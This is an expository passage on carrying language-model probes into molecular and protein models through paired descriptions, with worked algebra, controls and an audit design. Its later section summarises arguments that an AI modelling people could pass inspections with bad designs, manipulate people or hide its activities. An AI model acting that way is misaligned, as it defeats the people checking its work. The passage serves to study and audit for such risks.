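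Liu, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-modal Molecule Structure-text Model for Text-based Retrieval and Editing*, built MoleculeSTM from 281,000 pairs in the PubChem database. One network processes a molecule, as a SMILES string or as a graph of atoms and bonds, and another processes its description. Both learn from the pairs by contrastive training, as in CLIP. Four of the pairs show what the texts contain:

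| Molecule | Part of its description | What this depends on besides structure |
|---|---|---|
| Benzene | A sweet odour | The human sense of smell |
| Phenol | Both a manufactured chemical and a natural substance | Industry and living things |
| Aspirin | A slightly bitter taste | The human sense of taste |
| Benzylpenicillin | An antibacterial drug and a drug allergen | Bacteria, medicine and the immune system |

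A molecule's structure influences all of these properties but isn't enough to predict them. Predicting that benzylpenicillin is an antibacterial drug and an allergen also requires knowing a lot about bacteria and immune systems, and predicting whether factories make phenol requires knowing about industry.

The choice of molecules also reflects human interests. The pairs cover 250,000 of the roughly 112 million molecules then in PubChem, or about one in 450. Presumably most of these have descriptions because somebody found them useful, dangerous or common. The tests have a similar slant. One takes its descriptions from DrugBank, a database of medicines, and they cover each drug's history and regulatory status as well as its chemistry.

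Some of the text only restates the molecule's structure. For example, the description of benzylpenicillin names the group attached to position 6 of its ring. Most descriptions also begin with the molecule's name, and a systematic chemical name spells out the structure. Liu and colleagues made a second version of the data that replaces the names with "This molecule", but the sentence about the ring remains. A system could therefore match many molecules to their texts using only structural words, without connecting structure to odour or use.

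### Proteins, cells and captions from language models

*BIOVERSE* (Tsou, Ozery-Flato and colleagues, 2025) connects scientific models to a language model that can answer questions about their inputs. A small network converts the activation for a protein, molecule or cell into a vector that the language model processes like a word. The first training stage updates this network and keeps both models fixed. An optional second stage also trains a small set of weights added to the language model.

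For proteins, the pairs link sequences from UniProt with terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what proteins do, which processes they take part in and where in the cell they are found. Tsou and colleagues kept only terms with experimental support. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also means every label comes from an experiment somebody chose to do. They acknowledge that curated vocabularies may bias the system's reasoning and limit its coverage.

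BioVERSE then answered questions about protein function, and another language model scored its answers against reference answers. The average score was 0.33 in the best setting, compared with at most 0.07 for language models that received only the raw sequence. Tsou and colleagues describe this as zero-shot transfer because the pairs contain short terms while the test requires long descriptions. But both are about what proteins do, so the pairs cover much of the knowledge being tested.

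The protein model does affect the result. With the small network trained equally in both cases, the average was 0.27 with a protein model of 458 million parameters and 0.19 with one of 8 million. Testing a protein model with random weights would show how much of the 0.19 comes from the pairs.

For cells, the task was to name the cell type from gene activity. BioVERSE was right 61% of the time, and its language model alone 37%. Always guessing the most common type would score 42%. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger language model, scored 78% using only a list of each cell's most active genes. Biologists have written at length about genes by name, so a text model can answer such questions without training on cell data.

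Language models now write many of the descriptions. In *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2026) used one to write 52.4 million captions for 1.8 million protein structures, based on up to 59 annotations per structure. Some annotations are computed from the atoms' coordinates and add no facts beyond the structure, although people chose what to measure. Others come from databases and scientific papers. The captions may also contain claims that the language model added. In a sample of 80 captions, precision was 89.8%, which suggests that about a tenth of the properties they described did not match the annotations. If someone used such captions to compare a language model with a protein model, some of the agreement could come from the model that wrote the captions.

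### A transferred probe is a probe trained on text scores

The influence of the pairs is easiest to see in an affine map fitted by ridge regression. The result below follows from algebra alone, so it holds whatever the two models have learned.

Let *xᵢ* be the language model's activation on description *i* and *yᵢ* the molecular model's activation on the matching molecule. Subtract the average from each set, so that the offset disappears, and put the activations into the rows of two matrices, *X* and *Y*. To carry a probe, we need the reverse map, from the target to the source. Ridge regression chooses the matrix *N* that minimizes

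Σ ‖*xᵢ* − *Nyᵢ*‖² + α‖*N*‖²

and the solution is

*Nᵀ* = (*YᵀY* + α*I*)⁻¹*YᵀX*

where *I* is the identity matrix. If *w* is a probe in the language model, the carried probe is

*Nᵀw* = (*YᵀY* + α*I*)⁻¹*Yᵀ*(*Xw*)

The product *Xw* is the list of scores *sᵢ* = *w·xᵢ* that the probe gives to the descriptions. Now suppose we forget the map and train a new probe *u* in the molecular model, using these scores as labels. Ridge regression minimizes

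Σ (*sᵢ* − *u·yᵢ*)² + α‖*u*‖²

and gives

*u* = (*YᵀY* + α*I*)⁻¹*Yᵀs*

where *s* is the same list of scores. So *u* and *Nᵀw* are the same vector.

This example uses four invented molecules. The molecular model's activation has one number for size and one for acidity. The language model's activation has one number for medicine and one for food, and its probe for medicines is *w* = (2, −1).

| Molecule | Its description calls it | Text activation | Text score | Molecular activation |
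|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small acid | A food preservative | (−2, 3) | −7 | (−1, 1) |
| Small non-acid | A solvent | (−2, −1) | −3 | (−1, −1) |
| Large acid | A painkiller | (3, −1) | 7 | (1, 1) |
| Large non-acid | A sedative | (1, −1) | 3 | (1, −1) |

With α = 4, *YᵀY* + α*I* is 8 times the identity matrix, and the map is *x*₁ ≈ *y*₁ + 0.25*y*₂ and *x*₂ ≈ −0.5*y*₁ + 0.5*y*₂. The carried probe is therefore

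2 × (1, 0.25) − 1 × (−0.5, 0.5) = (2.5, 0)

Training directly on the scores gives (7 + 3 + 7 + 3)/8 = 2.5 for size and (−7 + 3 + 7 − 3)/8 = 0 for acidity, so the probe is again (2.5, 0). A chemist's ratings of −7, −3, 7 and 3 for the four molecules would have produced the same probe without a language model.

This probe scores both medicines 2.5 and both other molecules −2.5, so it separates the two groups perfectly. But it measures only size, so it would score a large dye as highly as the painkiller.

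The carried probe is thus a supervised probe with labels taken from the descriptions. Its retention depends partly on how closely the text scores match the labels used to train the native probe. If both probes use the same molecules and the scores match the labels exactly, retention is 100% by construction.

Steering vectors have a similar property. If *M* is the ridge map from source to target, a carried vector is

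*Mv* = *c*₁*y*₁ + *c*₂*y*₂ + … + *cₙyₙ*

where each weight *cᵢ* = *xᵢ·*(*XᵀX* + α*I*)⁻¹*v* depends only on the texts. So the vector is a weighted sum of the molecules' activations, much like a native difference of means, but the texts decide how much each molecule counts.

The identity also applies to ridge maps between two language models, such as Sadeghi and Becker's, but in that case both models process the same sentence, so the target receives everything that the source's score is based on. When the target is a molecular model, it receives only the molecule, while the source's score may depend on facts found only in the description.

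The equality is exact only for ridge regression with the same α for every coordinate of the source activation. It is not exact for rotations or for nonlinear maps like the one in BioVERSE, but these maps still get their information about which molecule goes with which text from the pairs.

### Why a transferred probe might succeed

If a transferred probe for "drug allergen" also works on molecules that were not in the fitting data, the target model's activations predict the label, which can be useful in itself. But the probe could work for at least three reasons. The model may represent something close to the concept, the concept may correlate with simple structural features, or the map may have memorised its pairs and the new molecules may resemble them.

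| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The map memorised its pairs | Leave whole families out of the fitting data | The probe fails on the missing families |
| The map memorised its pairs | Fit the map on shuffled pairs | It fits them almost as well as the correct pairs |
| The map memorised a label for each family | Train the probe on a random label for each family | It predicts these labels almost as well as the real ones |
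| The concept correlates with simple structure | Replace the activations with a list of structural features | The probe works about as well |
| The concept correlates with simple structure | Give the target model random weights | The probe works about as well |

If the probe passes all five tests, the first explanation becomes more plausible, though still not certain.

Leaving out individual molecules is too weak a test, because close relatives remain in the training data. For two of their three tests, Liu and colleagues removed every molecule whose structure exactly matched one in their training pairs, but a penicillin could stay in the test if the training pairs contained only other penicillins. The third test uses ATC codes, which classify drugs by the organ they act on and what they treat. About half of its 3,007 pairs involve molecules that are also in the training data, with differently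 worded text.

Proteins have the same problem. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Protein as a Second Language for LLMs*, note that proteins with the same Gene Ontology term are often homologs. They reduced duplicates in their dataset by grouping sequences that were at least 70% similar and keeping one from each group. They also warn that less similar proteins can still have much the same function. A strict test would therefore leave out the entire protein family.

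The test with random family labels is a control task, a method researchers developed for probes in language models. The experimenter assigns each family of molecules a label by coin toss, trains the probe on some members of each family, and tests it on the others. The labels have no chemical meaning, so the probe can succeed only by recognising families and memorising their labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For example, a probe with 90% accuracy on allergens and 85% on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 percentage points.

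The last two tests change the target because the source supplies only labels. We would learn little about the molecular model from noise in the source model, although such noise exposed the problem with stitching. For structural features, one could start with molecular weight, counts of each element and common groups of atoms. In the example with four molecules, size alone would do as well as the carried probe.

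A property test by Liu and colleagues shows why the comparison with an untrained target matters. They trained networks with different starting weights on eight tasks, such as predicting toxicity, and averaged the scores, where 50 is chance. The string network scored 69.8 whether it started from random weights or had first been trained on 500 million molecules. First training it on descriptions as well raised the score to 73.3. Training on each task's labels may have hidden some benefit of the earlier training. Still, a good result with a trained molecular model doesn't by itself show that its training on molecules helped. For graph networks, however, the best earlier training on molecules raised the average from 70.0 to 73.5.

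### Before and after training on descriptions

For MoleculeSTM's main results, Liu and colleagues took a trained molecular network and a trained text network and adjusted all the weights in both using pairs of molecules and text descriptions. Any test of the finished system may therefore detect knowledge that the molecular network acquired from the descriptions.

They also tried keeping both networks fixed and training only the small projections between them, which is closer to the maps in earlier sections. The table shows how often the system with SMILES strings picked the right text out of 20 for a given molecule, where chance is 5%.

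| Text to find | Text of the most similar molecule in the pairs | Only projections trained | Whole system trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description | 16% | 20% | 91% |
| Effects on the body | 6% | 18% | 76% |
| ATC code | 8% | 16% | 46% |

Most of the final accuracy comes from changing the networks. With fixed networks, the system does three to four times better than chance, so their activations contain something relevant. But for general descriptions, this system is only slightly better than finding the most similar molecule in the pairs and comparing its text with the 20 choices. The graph version gained more from the projections, scoring 21% compared with 7% for the similar-molecule method.

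Liu and colleagues also tested networks with random weights, which scored about 5%. But the projections were random too, and trained networks with random projections also scored about 5%. The untrained-target test described above would instead train the projections on top of an untrained molecular network.

### Does the model use the concept?

As with the phrases for image classifiers, even a probe that passes every test may detect something that the model encodes but doesn't use. A molecular model could encode the ring in penicillins because doing so helps it fill in missing symbols in a string. An allergen probe could then work by detecting the ring, though the model's task has nothing to do with allergies. Steering the model can test whether it uses what the probe detects.

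Liu and colleagues did something similar with a separate model that generates molecules. They fitted an adaptor from this model's activations to MoleculeSTM's shared space, using only molecules. For each of 200 molecules, they looked for an activation close to both the original molecule and a text prompt, and turned that activation into a molecule. This resembles transferring a steering vector from text, except that each molecule gets its own displacement and the shared space had already been trained on pairs of molecules and text.

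The table shows how often the measured property moved the right way for four of their prompts. Each method had five attempts per molecule.

| Prompt | Random direction | Random changes to the molecule | Text prompt, string version | Text prompt, graph version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soluble in water | 35% | 52% | 62% | 68% |
| More hydrogen bond donors | 3% | 20% | 29% | 61% |
| Like a drug | 38% | 28% | 37% | 40% |
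| Not like a drug | 37% | 71% | 59% | 78% |

The clearest success is with hydrogen bond donors, groups of atoms that one can count in the structure. Text prompts for making a molecule more like a drug, as measured by a standard formula, worked no better than random directions. With a stricter threshold for improvement, the prompts succeeded in 9% and 14% of cases, compared with 5% for random directions. Making a molecule less like a drug was easy even with random changes. So the method can steer a molecular model with text, but these results are weak evidence that the model has a concept of a drug.

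### Maps without pairs

If the pairs bring in human knowledge, an obvious alternative is to fit a map without them. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, do this for text embeddings, which are single vectors that represent whole texts. Their method, vec2vec, learns from one million embeddings from each of two models, computed on different texts from the same collection. It trains a translator *F* from the first space to the second and a translator *G* back. Both pass through a shared middle space, and training imposes four conditions:

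1. A discriminator, a network trained to tell translated embeddings from real ones, should fail. Another discriminator applies the same test in the middle space.
2. Passing an embedding through the middle space and back to its own model should restore it.
3. Translating there and back should also restore it, so *G*(*F*(*x*)) ≈ *x*.
4. Similarities between embeddings should stay the same after translation.

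The conditions work together. For one pair of models, leaving out any one of the third condition, the fourth condition or the discriminator in the middle space reduced accuracy from 91% to 0%.

Jha and colleagues tested each translated embedding by finding its nearest neighbour among 8,192 real embeddings. For models built on different base networks, the nearest neighbour came from the right text 82% to 100% of the time, compared with 0% without translation. Some models with the same base network matched almost perfectly without translation. These results are strong evidence that text models can share enough geometry to identify individual texts without paired examples.

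Results were less reliable as conditions moved away from the training set-up.

| Test | How often the nearest embedding was the right one |
|---|---|
| Texts from the training collection | 82% to 100% |
| Medical records | 1% to 60% |
| Texts, translated into CLIP's space | 0% to 35% |
| Texts, translated out of CLIP's space | 0% to 72% |

The first two rows cover models with different base networks. CLIP's different training was enough to make some translations fail entirely, even though both models processed the same kind of text.

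Training is also unstable. With related models, 14 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy, but only 3 of 15 did with unrelated models. Jha and colleagues report the best of several runs. Someone without known pairs would need another way to tell which runs had worked. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) pursues the same goal with linear transformations. A linear map would be easier to use for transferring probes, because the rule for transferring them needs a matrix.

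Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, match images with text by comparing distances within each kind of data. If two images are close together, their partners in text should be close too. In its simplest form, the task is to find the pairing π that minimizes

Σᵢⱼ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D′*π(*i*)π(*j*))²

where *D* contains the distances between images and *D′* those between texts. Across four datasets, Schnaus and colleagues found many sets of items that could be matched this way. They also built an image classifier without any image-text pairs, with accuracy they describe as non-trivial. They developed a technique for choosing sets that are likely to match, so their successes don't show that an arbitrary set would.

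### Why molecules are a harder case

Distances alone may not determine which points correspond. In network A from the shapes-and-colours example, the four pictures form a square, which looks the same after eight rotations and reflections. Each gives a pairing that preserves every distance and would also satisfy all of vec2vec's conditions. The shape probe detects shape correctly under two of the eight pairings, is reversed under another two, and detects colour under the remaining four. Large collections of text are much less symmetrical, which is presumably why vec2vec can work.

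The two collections also have to cover similar topics. If both contain many texts on sport and few on tax law, the translator can match large groups with large groups. Jha and colleagues assume that both are text in the same language, and their conjecture covers only models trained with the same objective on the same kind of data.

This assumption fails in several ways for general text and molecules. Most sentences are not about a molecule. People often write about aspirin but never mention most molecules, while a chemical database may list each of them once. The distances between molecules also differ. Texts about aspirin resemble texts about other painkillers, but a molecular model may place aspirin next to salicylic acid, which has a similar structure but is used to treat acne.

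Training might still appear to succeed. A flexible translator could fool the discriminators and recover every embedding after a round trip while matching painkillers with, say, long carbon chains. These checks measure whether the translation is reversible and whether its output looks normal, and a wrong correspondence can pass both.

One could make the collections more alike by using only descriptions of the molecules in the database, without saying which molecule each one describes. The map would then learn from less human information, but people would still have chosen the molecules and written the descriptions.

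## Looking for knowledge of people in a scientific model

Some AI safety researchers have proposed building powerful AI that understands science and engineering but not people. Its builders would have to check that it had not learned about people anyway. Probes transferred from a language model seem well suited to this, because language models represent many concepts about people for which nobody has labelled molecules or simulations. But people's choices also affect scientific data, so a probe that succeeds may have detected only traces of those choices rather than knowledge of people.

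### The case for AI without human models

In the 2019 blog post *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant use "human model" to mean a part of an AI system that captures how people think, behave or judge, such as a network that predicts whether people will approve of an outcome. Their main worry is that such a model makes the system's work harder to check. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit system and people inspect the design before building it. If the AI knows what people find convincing, it may produce a design that only looks good.

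For example, suppose half of an AI's designs are good and all the good ones pass inspection. If 10% of the bad ones also pass, 91% of the designs that pass are good. If knowledge of the inspectors lets the AI get 60% of its bad designs through, that share falls to 63%.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a system that pursues the wrong goal because of a bug could do more harm if the goal concerns people than if it concerns abstract puzzles. With a good model of human psychology, it could also manipulate people, hide its activities from them, or predict what they will overlook. They add that a detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer.

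Under a later proposal, STEM AI, developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would then audit it with interpretability tools to confirm that it was not modeling anything else.

Other proposals remove the system's knowledge of itself. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* describes a system that learns about the world, perhaps from the whole internet, but has no concept of "me". It would know a lot about people, but it would not know that its answers affect anything, so it could not choose them for their effects. A commenter agreed that this would probably be safe but objected that nobody knows how to build it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains data and estimates the probabilities of answers, and that has no lasting goals or awareness of its own situation.

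There are several objections to leaving out human models:

- Many useful tasks involve people. Even a transit system has to suit its passengers.
- A system that cannot think about people cannot help to make other AI systems safe for them. It could make powerful technology easier to build without making it safer.
- If people check the system's reasoning and correct it, their corrections teach it something about them.
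- Learning to reason from human text may be much easier than learning it from scratch, so competitors who use such text could build better systems.

Ostarkov, Semakin and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence on the last objection. In *General-purpose foundation models surpass specialized ones on chemical property prediction tasks*, they compared general models with 11 models trained mainly on molecular structures. For each task, they provided 60 molecules with known values and asked for predictions on 40 others. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

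| Property | GPT-6 Astra | Best chemistry model |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Energy of the lowest empty orbital | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Free energy of hydration | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Solubility in water | 0.92 | −4.66 |
| Lipophilicity (preference for fat over water) | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Blocking the enzyme BACE1 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

The values come from public benchmarks, so the general models may have memorised some of them. When Ostarkov and colleagues shuffled the 60 known values, the general models did unexpectedly well. They point out that a chemist would also ignore nonsensical examples and rely on prior knowledge, so this control cannot distinguish memorised answers from an understanding of chemistry. The general models are presumably also much larger, so human text is not the only difference.

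More data nearly closed the gap. With 1,000 known values for the orbital energy, Astra scored 0.93 and the best chemistry model scored 0.91. With 10,000 values, a chemistry model reached 0.97. A science-only system may therefore be competitive when many measurements are available, at least for narrow predictions like these.

### Traces of chemists in chemical data

Kumar and Garrabrant warn that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who designed them. The same is true of molecules. ChEMBL, a public database of how strongly molecules act on proteins, links each measurement to a publication. Blevins and Quigley (2025), in *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, used these links to connect molecules with 1,815 authors, each with more than 30 publications and 600 molecules. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.)

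They described each molecule by a fingerprint, a list of 2,048 yes-or-no entries recording which small groups of atoms it contains, and trained a classifier to predict an author of the paper. No test molecule had the same core structure as a training molecule. The classifier's top prediction was correct 27% of the time, and its top five included a correct author 60% of the time. Predictions based only on how often each author occurs would give 0.03% and 0.15%.

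Blevins and Quigley then tried to predict whether a molecule is active against a given protein. One model received the protein's identity and the 1,815 author probabilities, but not the fingerprint. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a random active case scores higher than a random inactive one. Chance is 0.5.

| Information about the molecule | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Molecular weight | 0.517 |
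| Author probabilities | 0.652 |
| Fingerprint | 0.656 |
| Author probabilities and fingerprint | 0.658 |

The author probabilities work as well as the fingerprint, so a model could predict activity by recognising a chemist's style and favourite targets. This does not prove that models do so, because the author probabilities are calculated from the fingerprint and still gave the second model a lot of structural information. When Blevins and Quigley tried to recover individual fingerprint entries from the probabilities, the median AUROC was about 0.9. A stricter test would keep each author's molecules entirely in either the training set or the test set. Blevins and Quigley recommend such a test but do not report one.

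Engineered DNA also carries traces of who made it. Nielsen and Voigt (2018), in *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA*, trained a network on 42,364 sequences from 2,230 laboratories, and it identified the right laboratory 48% of the time. They often found that only a combination of individually common choices distinguished a laboratory. *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2022) reports on a competition with 81,833 plasmids, the small DNA molecules that laboratories use to carry genes. The winning team picked the right one of 1,314 categories 82% of the time, though the teams also received some basic information about each plasmid. The third-placed team used only methods based on short stretches of DNA, with no neural network, and still had the right category among its top ten guesses at least 93% of the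 time. So a model can pick up these traces without a sophisticated understanding of people.

Habits also influence which experiments people run. *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (Jia, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) examines crystals made from metal oxides and amines, a class of nitrogen compounds. Of the 415 amines in published structures, 17% appear in 79% of the structures. To test whether popular amines work better, Jia and colleagues ran 548 experiments on 55 amines, with the acidity and amount of amine chosen at random. At least one experiment gave a good crystal for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and for 21 of the 28 others (75%). The difference could be chance, but there is no sign that popular amines work better. All 55 were easy to buy, and the popular ones were not significantly cheaper.

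Jia and colleagues then trained some models on 467 reactions that people had chosen and others on 370 random ones. They tested both groups of models on 110 new reactions.

| Training reactions | Accuracy | AUROC | Successful reactions identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by people | 69% | 0.64 | 46% |
| Chosen at random | 79% | 0.80 | 85% |

The model trained on human choices was not much better than always predicting failure, which would have been right 63% of the time. It predicted failure for all 23 reactions on which the two models disagreed, but 16 of them succeeded. The comparison somewhat favours random training data, because the test reactions were also random.

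A model trained on such data can learn human habits as if they were facts about chemistry, without necessarily representing people. It may place one laboratory's molecules close together because they share an unusual ring, without representing the laboratory or its aims. Kumar and Garrabrant worry mainly about knowledge of how people judge and react, and an audit that detects a chemist's style has not found that kind of knowledge.

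### Steps of an audit

Suppose auditors want to know whether a molecular model represents the idea that a molecule was designed by people rather than produced by an organism. They could proceed as follows.

1. **Name the concept.** It has to be narrow enough for two people to label the same molecules in the same way. "Knows about people" is too vague. "Designed by people and not known to occur in nature" is workable.
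2. **Build the probe in a language model.** The auditors train it on labelled descriptions, test it on others and compare it with a classifier that uses only the words.
3. **Fit the map.** They run descriptions through the language model and the matching molecules through the molecular model, leaving out whole families of molecules for the test.
4. **Choose the test molecules.** These come from the missing families and include designed and natural molecules of similar size and composition. Otherwise the probe could succeed by measuring size.
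5. **Compare.** The auditors score the same molecules with the transferred probe, a native probe, a probe trained on fingerprints and a probe transferred to an untrained copy of the molecular model.

A transferred probe is in effect a new probe trained on the text scores. If every mention of human design were removed from the descriptions in step 3 to keep the map from learning the concept from them, the scores would contain little about the concept. The audit can therefore show only whether the molecular model's activations are enough to reproduce a distinction that people have written down.

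The fingerprint comparison is essential because fingerprints are enough to identify many chemists. Here is how the main results could be interpreted:

| Transferred probe | Native probe | Fingerprint probe | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works as well | The concept follows from simple structure |
| Works | Works | Works much less well | The model represents something related to the concept |
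| Fails | Works | Any result | The map or the text probe lost the concept |
| Fails | Fails | Any result | The model lacks the concept in linear form, or the audit is too weak |

In the second row, the untrained copy shows whether the model's training on molecules is responsible.

Step 4 also limits which concepts can be audited. People designed some molecules and not others, but molecules don't differ in how much deception or approval they involve. A purely molecular model therefore has no inputs on which to test for deception and approval, the concepts that matter most to Kumar and Garrabrant. A system that also processes engineering problems written in words might have such inputs, but its training data would probably contain more about people.

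### How many test cases?

An audit also needs enough test cases to detect a weak signal. Suppose the probe has an AUROC of 0.95 in the language model, and assume that a native probe in the molecular model would do equally well. If the transferred probe retains 30% of the above-chance performance, its AUROC is

0.5 + 0.3 × (0.95 − 0.5) = 0.635

The 30% is hypothetical, and it is much lower than the 81% to 91% that Sadeghi and Becker found between language models.

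A useless probe will also score above 0.5 about half the time, by luck. With *m* positive and *n* negative cases, the standard error of its AUROC is

√((*m* + *n* + 1) / (12*mn*))

The standard error is 0.058 with 50 cases of each kind and 0.092 with 20 of each. If the auditors accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, they need a score more than 1.645 standard errors above 0.5. That threshold is 0.595 for the larger audit and 0.652 for the smaller one, so the expected score of 0.635 exceeds it only in the larger audit.

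Actual scores vary around the expected score. The next table shows how often an audit would detect a real signal, estimated with a standard approximation.

| Retention | Expected AUROC | 20 of each | 50 of each | 200 of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.57 | 18% | 31% | 76% |
| 30% | 0.635 | 42% | 76% | Over 99% |
| 81% | 0.86 | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

At 30% retention, the smaller audit would miss the signal more than half the time, and even the larger one would miss it about a quarter of the time. An audit would need about 75 cases of each kind to detect it 90% of the time.

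These estimates are optimistic because they treat the molecules as independent. Fifty molecules from five families may provide little more evidence than five molecules. Testing many concepts also requires a stricter threshold. With 20 concepts and a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, the auditors should expect one false alarm if the model represents none of them. Reducing the risk to 0.25% per concept keeps the chance of any false alarm near 5%, but it lowers the chance of detecting the 0.635 signal with 50 cases of each kind from 76% to 31%.

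A score near 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent. If an audit with 50 cases of each kind gives 0.52, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.63, so the true value could be almost as high as in the example.

### Planting a signal

More test cases do not help if the map or the text probe is at fault. Auditors therefore need a positive control, a case in which they know the signal is present. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026) tests whether 22 language models have memorised published properties of molecules, and uses 45 textbook boiling points as a positive control. As a negative control, it includes antiviral measurements from 2024 and 2025, which models are unlikely to have memorised. But only three of the models have a stated knowledge cut-off before those measurements came out, so the other 19 may have been trained on them.

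With a scientific model, auditors could create the positive control themselves by training a copy on data with a planted human signal. For a model that fills in missing symbols in chemical strings, they could invent a chemist who makes only molecules with fluorine or sulphur, but not both. They would tag those molecules' strings with the chemist's name and all other strings with a different tag. During training, the copy would sometimes have to fill in the tag, so it would learn to recognise the chemist's molecules. A second copy would train on the same strings without tags.

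The auditors would then add the imaginary chemist to the written descriptions and audit both copies, fitting a separate map for each and removing the tags from the test strings. The test set should contain equal numbers of molecules with neither element, only fluorine, only sulphur and both. A linear probe that uses only the presence of the two elements would then do no better than chance.

| Copy with tags | Copy without tags | Conclusion |
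|---|---|---|
| Signal found | No signal | The audit can detect a signal of this strength |
| No signal | No signal | The audit is too weak, or the copy never learned the tag |
| Signal found | Signal found | The signal does not depend on the tags, so this is not a valid control |

In the second case, the auditors can check whether the copy fills in hidden tags correctly. If it does, the audit has missed something the copy learned, and they should not trust its null result for the real model either. They can also tag only 10% or 1% of the strings to find the weakest signal the audit detects.

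A planted signal is probably easier to find than real knowledge of people, because the copy learns it directly from a clear label. A null result is convincing only if the method can detect the planted signal, but real knowledge could still be spread over many directions or depend on combinations that a linear probe misses.

### Why self-knowledge is harder to test

A language model can process sentences about itself and sentences about other things, so researchers can compare its activations on the two. Every input to a molecular model is a molecule, and none refers to the model. Without positive cases, researchers can't train a native probe or calculate an AUROC. A map would still turn a language model's probe for "this text is about me" into some direction in the molecular model, but as with "jealousy" in an image classifier, nobody could check what the direction means.

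The original probe may also be misleading. Language models learn from many texts about AI assistants, and developers train them to describe themselves as AI assistants. A probe for self-reference might therefore detect any text about chatbots, and a molecular model would not need to know about chatbots to know about itself.

A limited literature search found no published test for self-knowledge in a model of molecules or physics. Some simpler forms of self-knowledge could be tested, but a positive result for each would also have a less interesting explanation.

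| What the model might represent | Inputs to compare | Simpler explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs it produced | Frames it predicted and frames from an ordinary simulation | Predicted frames contain typical errors |
| When it is likely to be wrong | Molecules whose energies it predicts well and badly | The difficult molecules are larger or less familiar |
| What kind of machine it is | Designs for neural networks and for other machines | It knows about neural networks but not that it is one |

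The first comparison suits a model such as Walrus, which makes long predictions by processing its own earlier output. For the first two comparisons, researchers can generate the labels automatically, so they can easily train a native probe and don't need a transferred one. The third requires a model that processes engineering designs.

None of these would show whether a system connects its own outputs with their effects on the world, which is the question behind *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*. A physics model, for example, could recognise its own blurry frames without representing that anyone will look at them.

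### When a transferred probe is worth using

The main advantage of transferred probes is that they can be trained without labels in the target model. After fitting one map, auditors can try any concept they can build a probe for in the language model. This makes it practical to screen hundreds of concepts, including ones for which nobody has labelled a molecule.

However, a native probe is better where labels exist, because it learns from them directly. For example, ChEMBL has more than 600 molecules for each of the 1,815 authors, so there is no need to transfer a probe for a chemist's style from text.

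Transferred probes also save less labelling than they seem to, because auditors still need labelled test molecules to measure an AUROC. Fifty of each kind may be enough to train a rough native probe. Auditors could train it on four fifths of the molecules, test it on the rest, and repeat with a different fifth held out until they have tested every molecule. A transferred probe is therefore most useful when there are enough labels for a test but too few to train a good native probe in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

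Auditors could screen many concepts with transferred probes, then label more molecules and train native probes for the concepts that stand out. They should also label molecules for a few of the most worrying concepts that did not stand out, since a transferred probe with low retention could easily have missed them.
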